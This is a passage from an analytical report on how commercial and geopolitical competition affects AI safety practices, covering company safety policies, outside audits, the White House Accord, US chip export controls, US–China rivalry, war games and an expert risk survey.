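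The reasoning is the same as in the more pessimistic models of an AI race, where a company sees little point in restraint because somebody else will create the danger anyway. This argument has some force when one AI model is enough to create the danger. For example, if criminals can already get detailed help with a biological weapon from one model, a second such model may add little risk. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each carelessly trained model adds another chance of an accident.

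These clauses show that the companies planned for a careless rival, but they don't show that either has relaxed a safeguard because of one. There is stronger evidence of that from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

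Kaplan, a senior executive, named competitors as a reason for weakening a safety promise, so the motive does not have to be inferred. But the statement does not establish that competition was the only reason. Anthropic had also found it difficult to measure how dangerous a model was, and governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for. The company also added some obligations, including regular public reports on risk. Dropping a promise to stop does not necessarily mean dropping a test, since Anthropic could have gone on testing exactly as before while giving itself more freedom to continue after a bad result.

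The revised policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on expected progress rather than observations of its current models.

### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is the clearest public example of a leading company slowing down while rivals were close. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when new shareholders might have preferred to hear that it was moving quickly.

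Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments, then use what they have learned when the large training run begins.

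This estimate also makes the delay weaker evidence that companies can resist competition. If Anthropic gave up only a few days of progress, it sacrificed little. The commercial loss may have been larger, since customers might have to wait six more weeks for a new product. Even if the delay set progress back only two or three days, six weeks could be enough to close a gap in the security around the model's parameters, and a thief who stole the parameters would undo much of the company's other safety work.

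Readers of StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic had also moved many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing the company's original schedule. Anthropic may also have been able to wait because it was ahead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's newest model first among public models that month, so the delay would fit a policy of slowing down only when ahead of competitors.

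A second measure may slow Anthropic down more. The company said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, AI able to take over all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. The delay can exceed 14 days because the company waits again with each new model, but it is still modest because researchers meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

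The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. It planned to release the model's parameters, so it could not rely on filters, which users might remove. The model still led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in early December. Most customers probably have little use for a model that can break into computers, but a company may find it much harder to remove a dangerous ability that customers pay for.

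Competition may encourage some safety work. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, since it justifies running a leading AI company while warning about AI. He also admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the field.

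### A faster pace and less time to test

Competition is harder to resist when every company is moving faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

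METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Progress may also be faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier work.

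METR's estimate implies that companies are more tempted to shorten tests even if no rival has come closer, though METR did not measure testing times. Suppose a company used to release a model every six months and tested each one for six weeks. If it now makes the same progress in three months and releases models accordingly, six weeks of testing takes up half of the interval between releases instead of a quarter. The company would also lose as much progress in a complete six-week halt as it used to lose in 12 weeks, or in about eight weeks if the pace has risen only 1.4-fold.

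AI could speed up testing as well, since a company can have models write and run tests, search for flaws in each other's answers and summarise the results. But people still have to decide whether to trust those results, and outside inspection takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR published it almost four months later, on 5 November, and Anthropic released new frontier models four days after that.

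In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company's public statements had been more reassuring than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. None of this shows that competition caused the discrepancy, and Anthropic let METR see and publish it.

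Competition more clearly limited what the public could see. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This protects Anthropic's commercial lead, but it could also be a genuine safety measure, since publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up all developers. Either way, other experts cannot check METR's conclusions as thoroughly as they could if the companies were not competing.

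### Outside assessors and the White House Accord

Outside inspection has nevertheless grown during the most competitive period so far. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI and each organisation set the scope of the work together. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

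Both companies let these people in, so rivalry does not always lead companies to drop whatever slows them down. Competition for staff or customers may have encouraged them, but they were also under pressure from outside the market. OpenAI signed its agreements after the Hugging Face attack and after both companies had joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

President Trump agreed the Accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. They explain that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The New York Times published its report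 on OpenAI's ignored warnings the same day as the Accord.

Such an agreement could help with the central problem of a race. An audit takes staff time and may delay a release, so a company that submits to one alone falls behind its competitors, but no leading company loses its place if they all submit. If auditors published enough, they could also provide the openness that makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

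The Accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, not a legal penalty. Basu sums up the terms as an agreement that companies will press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The Accord removes some of the disadvantage of being inspected, but it does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so a company that slows down is at as much of a disadvantage as before. It also leaves out Chinese developers.

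Deadlines came two months later. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they are to check are settled. The companies could use that month to prepare, or to try to shape the standards around what they already do. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". The Accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which could eventually give it some force.

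In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories work in the industry, and it is unlikely that so many of them invented the pressure. However, their statement is about slowing down, and they did not say that their employers had cut particular tests.

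### What would have happened without rivals

To measure the effect of competition, a researcher would need to know how long a company such as OpenAI would have tested the same model if no rival such as Anthropic or Google had been close. Nobody can observe that, and every available substitute has a flaw.

One substitute is to follow a company over time. OpenAI's testing appears to have shrunk from six months in 2022 and 2023 to days in 2025, while its rivals caught up. But other changes in those years could also explain the shorter testing. OpenAI gained experience, built automated tests and began releasing models more often, each a smaller step beyond the last, and a small step from a well-tested model may need less testing. Its revenue and staff also grew enormously, and large companies have release schedules whether or not they have close competitors.

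Comparing companies at the same moment avoids some of these problems. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their plans to control AI at least as capable as humans. Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind received a D-minus, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received Fs. Competition could explain why every grade was poor, but the plans might have been equally poor without it, because nobody yet knows how to control such AI reliably. Competition does not easily explain why Anthropic scored higher than other companies in the same market. Leadership and the beliefs of a company's staff probably matter too.

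Even a few sudden changes in a company's competitive position would provide better evidence than many anonymous complaints. If a rival unexpectedly released a much stronger model, researchers could compare the company's planned testing times with its actual ones. They could also check whether it tests for longer when it leads. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to see both schedules, and could publish the difference without revealing how either company trains its models. However, a company might also change its testing times because the rival's release showed that its earlier plans were too cautious or too lax.

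### Unequal prizes or ordinary haste

Even if competition did lead companies to cut safety work, it would still be unclear whether the uneven division of AI's rewards was the cause. Firms in every industry hurry products to market to bring in revenue and keep promises to customers. The OpenAI executives who insisted on finishing tests in time for a release sounded much like managers facing deadlines in other industries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later delayed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought investors could add to the pressure by themselves.

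For now, more than one AI company can succeed commercially. According to Basu, when the Accord was signed, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic had laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. The owners of the second-place company would still become extremely rich, so present earnings give neither company a reason to risk everything to be first.

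AI companies' expectations may matter more than their current valuations. If the first company to automate AI research pulls permanently ahead, a rival that gets there a few months later could lose most of the future market, and the companies' rewards would be far more unequal than those valuations suggest. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed, said that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. That belief gives a company a reason to hurry that an ordinary software firm lacks.

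AI companies also compete for reasons other than money. Amodei argues against stopping development partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The term for this in the race models is enmity, and a share of a rival's profits would not reduce it. Some people at AI companies may think the same way about each other, each believing that the technology would be safer in their own hands. They would race even if the profits were shared equally.

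Evidence could distinguish ordinary haste from a fear of losing everything if companies behaved differently when the stakes changed. Ordinary haste should be strongest before product launches and sales deadlines, and should affect minor products as much as frontier models. A fear of losing everything should be strongest for models that can speed up AI research, including those a company keeps for its own use. METR found that Anthropic's research was accelerating, but no one has yet published a comparison of how carefully companies test models that can speed up AI research and how carefully they test other models.

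In these cases, the pressure on companies to cut safety work came from investors, customers and a handful of rivals that already own frontier models, all of which benefit from uneven access. It did not come from angry workers, voters or poorer countries. Giving the public a larger income from AI could do a great deal of good, but it could also leave that pressure unchanged unless it reduced what a company stands to gain by beating its rivals.

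## Disputes between states over access to AI

Governments have so far used licences, tariffs and import bans in their disputes over AI, rather than armed force. The United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips it needs to build frontier models, China has begun to refuse chips that the United States is willing to sell, and other countries worry about depending on either of them. These disputes provide evidence on whether unequal ability to build AI makes states fear each other, and whether that fear makes anyone develop AI less carefully.

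### American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018, according to the World Bank. The biggest change came on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration issued controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, updated them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

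Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain irreversible dominance. The United States was ahead and feared losing its lead, so the dispute did not begin with a poorer country resenting a richer one.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended chip licensing to the whole world, with different terms for different tiers of countries, and controlled exports of some models' parameters. Buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures would have received the most advanced American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler,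 Travis & Rosenberg.

Industry and allied governments protested against the rule. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) notes that India, Singapore and Malaysia would have faced caps on American chips. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether countries would have improved their security in return for chips.

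The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China itself. Its decision in 2025 to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chip angered national-security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January 2026. Officials would now judge license applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. In return, exporters had to show that they were not delaying American orders, and could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as they sent to customers in the United States.

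The United States approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China held most of the chips back. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). That month Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of such chips to China in its latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company gave no reason.

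Washington was meanwhile trying to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. US guidance in May 2026 made clear that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain. Those firms could still rent chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this from 19 November. At the end of 2026, the main rules were as follows:

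- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, if they know that it will supply a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies.
- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up in the wrong hands. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
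- Exporters can apply to sell H200s and similar chips to China under the January terms.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, along with its control on models' parameters.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million points on the Bureau's scale of processing performance. The January terms cover chips that score less than 21,000, so about 570 of the most powerful ones would reach the threshold. That is far too few to train a frontier model, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

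### Slowing a rival or spurring it on

Denying a rival country AI chips may slow it down, or it may convince the country to hurry to make its own. Americans disagree about which effect matters more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for tighter export controls, warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to make its own. Nvidia called the controls "misguided". Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

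The controls have probably slowed China's AI development. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, one speaker quoted the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying that money had never been its problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Somala and Bye estimate that its total compute output is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The controls also restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which limits what Huawei can produce.

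The H200s in Hong Kong are the best evidence that denying China access to American technology also pushes it to become less dependent on that technology. An H200 has about as much raw processing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would have more than seven times the estimated capacity of Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Beijing left them in storage although Chinese companies needed more compute. Reuters attributes this to a wish to depend less on American technology. If so, four years of restrictions strengthened that wish, and an offer to sell did not reverse it.

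Chinese chips are also becoming more useful. DeepSeek said its V4.1 Flash model already serves substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, TechNode reported in December 2026. This does not show that DeepSeek could train a frontier model without Nvidia's chips, because training is harder than running a finished model and requires a great many chips to work together for weeks. Huawei may also find buyers abroad. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) thought Huawei's earlier systems would appeal especially to countries shut out of Western technology networks.

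China might have built up its chip industry even without the American chip controls. In 2017, before the controls began, its government announced that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. No one can observe how many chips Huawei would be making if Chinese companies had always been free to buy Nvidia's.

There is much less evidence that the controls have made Chinese developers hurry towards more capable models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that these developers are competing instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because of the constraints on the industry. A company that cannot carry out the largest training runs may avoid some of the danger that comes with them. However, in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of a race, a hostile country that is only somewhat behind may deploy a technology before understanding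 it. Controls that left China a few months behind could therefore be more dangerous than no controls, or than controls that left it many years behind.

China has also responded to limits on its access to technology by restricting its own exports. According to the World Bank, it has imposed export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and banned the export of technology for processing them. China suspended several of the latest measures until November 2026. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange a snowball effect and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage wherever it can, possibly including the Taiwan Strait. So far, the escalation has stayed within trade policy, and the suspension shows that it can be reversed.

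### American fears of Chinese models

Americans also worry about using too much Chinese AI. After a Chinese developer announced a fairly powerful open model in July 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked Washington to do more to restrict the use of such models in the United States, according to Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn* (2026).

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees made a similar case. The Record reports that they found start-ups and large companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models.

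A company that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, whereas Washington can stop a company's next shipment of imported chips at any time. The model could still have hidden flaws or loyalties, and its developer might stop releasing new versions after the company has built its products around it.

Commercial interests are hard to separate from security. Restrictions would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competitors, though the American open models that the chairs want would also compete with them. Less competition from China might give American developers more time for testing, but it would not reduce the pressure they put on each other, and Chinese developers could still sell everywhere else.

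### Countries that have to choose a supplier

Europe lacks companies at the frontier, and its officials fear depending on the United States and China. The EU's technology commissioner told the Financial Times that AI capabilities "are really strategic assets nowadays", Semafor reports. Sam Winter-Levy and a co-author named Leicht argued in Foreign Affairs in February 2026 that countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom have strong science but lack the money and compute to build frontier systems alone, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary, *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*. These countries would still suffer AI's harms, including lost jobs and cybercrime. They could side with one power, play the two against each other or pay for more independence.

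A state may be able to influence that choice without outright threats. The World Bank argues that relying heavily on another country for trade, defence or finance can by itself affect which technology a country buys. It draws a comparison with genetically modified crops, where states with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify an international agreement on the safety of genetically modified organisms early, while those closer to the United States were slower or never supported it. Such ties may also help explain who joined Pax Silica, an American initiative of 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. Most of its signatories rely on the United States for defence and trade more than it relies on them.

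Siding with a supplier doesn't guarantee access. Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration by the time the World Bank published its report, yet it is one of the five countries for which the United States introduced chip licences in November. Singaporean companies need a licence to get chips for a data centre in Singapore, while American companies don't, so ownership affects who can build AI even within an allied country. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said it would consider import restrictions or other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

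Becoming independent in AI is expensive, and a country that builds its own data centre may still need foreign chips and software to run it. The World Bank warns of a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country's attempt to build its own chips, models and data centres shrinks the shared market and raises costs for everyone. Poor countries suffer most, because they lose economies of scale and divert money from schools and hospitals. Unlike a private developer, a government that has promised national AI also cannot move its data centres abroad when residents object. Residents are already objecting in the Malaysian state of Johor, Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre hub. The World Bank recommends buying from several suppliers, using open-weight models and bargaining jointly with similar countries.

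Minerals offer less leverage than governments may hope. Developing countries have several of the raw materials needed for AI hardware, but few can process them, and mining companies cannot always extract them profitably.

Fear of dependence could add competitors to the AI race by leading more countries to develop AI. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, expects this fear to produce a more fragmented industry with closer ties to the military. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Bego warns that these ties could increase distrust between countries and that rival blocs could end up with incompatible systems.

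However, most of these countries are not trying to build the most capable models. Bego distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks smaller countries are better placed in the other two. In the race models, the added danger comes from more teams that might build the winning AI, not from more users of existing models. A French company that makes software for drones may create other dangers, but it gives OpenAI or DeepSeek little reason to shorten safety tests.

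Dependent countries have reacted with subsidies, alliances and complaints, but none has threatened to attack a leading AI power to stop it from getting further ahead. This fits the theory of preventive war, in which countries that have long been weaker have little to gain by fighting.

### Whether there is a race between the United States and China

Many American officials take such a race for granted. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. They also quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

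Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and two other co-authors challenged this view in *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper dated April 2026. One of them sets out the argument in Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits. The article argues that technology companies and investors have promoted the idea of a race to win contracts and avoid regulation. It gives several examples:

- In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.
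- In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could put American firms behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024, a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

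The article also argues that China has different aims. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan, concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's compute for a single project. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

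One reply is that a story can be true even if somebody profits from it. The article accepts that some people who talk about a race believe in it. Companies have also used the story to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. Belief in a race cannot alone explain both policies, so officials must have had other reasons for choosing between them. People who question the story can have interests too. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research organisations that, according to the article, influenced the Biden administration's controls.

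Companies can also race when their government does not. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Official plans can also change, and a government that thought superintelligence would decide the balance of power might not say so.

Beijing's recent actions are better evidence of its intentions than its plans are. A government that believed AGI was near and that the first country to reach it would dominate the world would probably want the 600,000 H200s immediately. Leaving them in Hong Kong makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which having its own chip industry matters more than a year of faster progress. This supports Rendall and colleagues' view that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but it is also consistent with an intention to race later, when nobody can cut off China's chip supply.

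Belief in an AI arms race could also help cause one, since a country that prepares for a race may provoke others to join it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the idea of an arms race wins US AI companies support from their own government and potentially from others. These companies therefore have little reason to correct the idea if it is wrong.

### Effects on safety cooperation

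The disputes seem to have made it harder to argue for safety in both China and the United States. The American AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was then at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. In the United States, conservatives criticised Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

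These are anecdotes, and people who dislike regulation would probably have opposed safety rules without China as an argument. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, for example, his main objection was that it singled out the largest models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the stronger claim that America's approach to China risks starting a conflict and upending progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Fully supporting that claim would require knowing how much the two countries would have agreed on without the chip controls.

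Some cooperation has survived. In November 2024, two years after the main controls began, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have given such assurances but doubt that every nuclear power would keep them. Transformer reports that in 2026 the United States and China were considering official talks on AI. Bessent, who has said that only the United States should set the standard for AI, would lead the American side.

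Export controls could help such talks succeed. A deal to slow AI development would require each side to know who is using large amounts of compute. The November rule already requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Officials designed these checks to keep chips from China but could adapt them to verify an agreement. China would have to accept similar checks at home, which it has less reason to do while the United States uses such information against Chinese companies.

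Britain is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, as well as India, Brazil and Indonesia, so countries that depend on foreign AI would have a say.

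A promise of human control does not require either superpower to give up a lead, which should make it easier to sign than a limit on chips or the speed of development. For the same reason, it may do little to reduce their fear of falling behind. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because each government would want to know what the inspectors might tell the other. Seeking an international agreement may also delay rules in Britain. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

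## War games, expert surveys and risk assessments

No country has fought a war over advanced AI, so nobody can study how often such wars start or how they affect AI development. Researchers instead run war games, ask experts for probabilities, or break a risk into steps and judge each one. The results are opinions, and they depend heavily on what the researchers asked people to assume.

### Playing out an AI race

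In the game Intelligence Rising, four or more teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and other developers of the game analysed it in 2024, using facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a war game in which, according to its developers, "a race dynamic generally emerges" between AI companies. In the games, companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Players negotiated international agreements in many games but had trouble making them robust. Cutting off a rival's chips slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

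These findings came from facilitators' impressions, not a tally, so "sometimes" could mean three games or fifteen. The rules also steer players towards racing, because the developers designed the game to resemble a race to advanced AI, partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks. Players risk nothing when they order an attack, whereas a real president would. The finding that companies promised safety and then neglected it is more informative, because a race does not by itself require them to do so.

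RAND, a US research organisation, has run a different kind of exercise, in which participants advise the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor presented a crisis in two stages. First, US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

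Faced with the same crisis, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American AI, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Fear of a rival could plausibly make development less careful in this way, because officials who have to decide within days cannot wait for thorough tests.

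The exercise cannot show whether China would start such a race, because the scenario begins with China doing so. The imagined programme would cost about a hundred times as much as Zhipu AI has raised. The exercise also cannot show whether China would accept an understanding or how it would react to an American build-up, since all the participants advise the American side. If Rendall and colleagues are right that talk of a race could push China into one, training officials on a scenario that assumes a race has already begun carries some risk.

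### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Of those who named their type of employer, about 45% worked at universities, while only 12 worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies.

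In September 2025, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them, and could revise their own answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

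By average severity, competitive dynamics ranked second and power centralisation fourth. The differences were tiny, as only 0.02 points on a five-point scale separated the top four risks:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical countermeasures | Experts who chose it as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
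| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

The study defined power centralisation as AI concentrating power and resources among certain groups, especially those that own or can use powerful AI. This covers several senses of uneven access. It defined competitive dynamics as companies or states racing to develop and use AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

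The experts rated the two risks separately, and the survey did not ask whether one causes the other, so the high rankings do not show that uneven access leads to unsafe development. An expert could think both very dangerous and still believe that companies would race just as hard if AI's benefits were widely shared.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so at most 80 people rated power centralisation and 68 rated competitive dynamics. All the experts could choose any three risks as their top concerns, and competitive dynamics ranked lower on that question. People who study AI races may understand the danger better than others, or they may study them because they were already worried.

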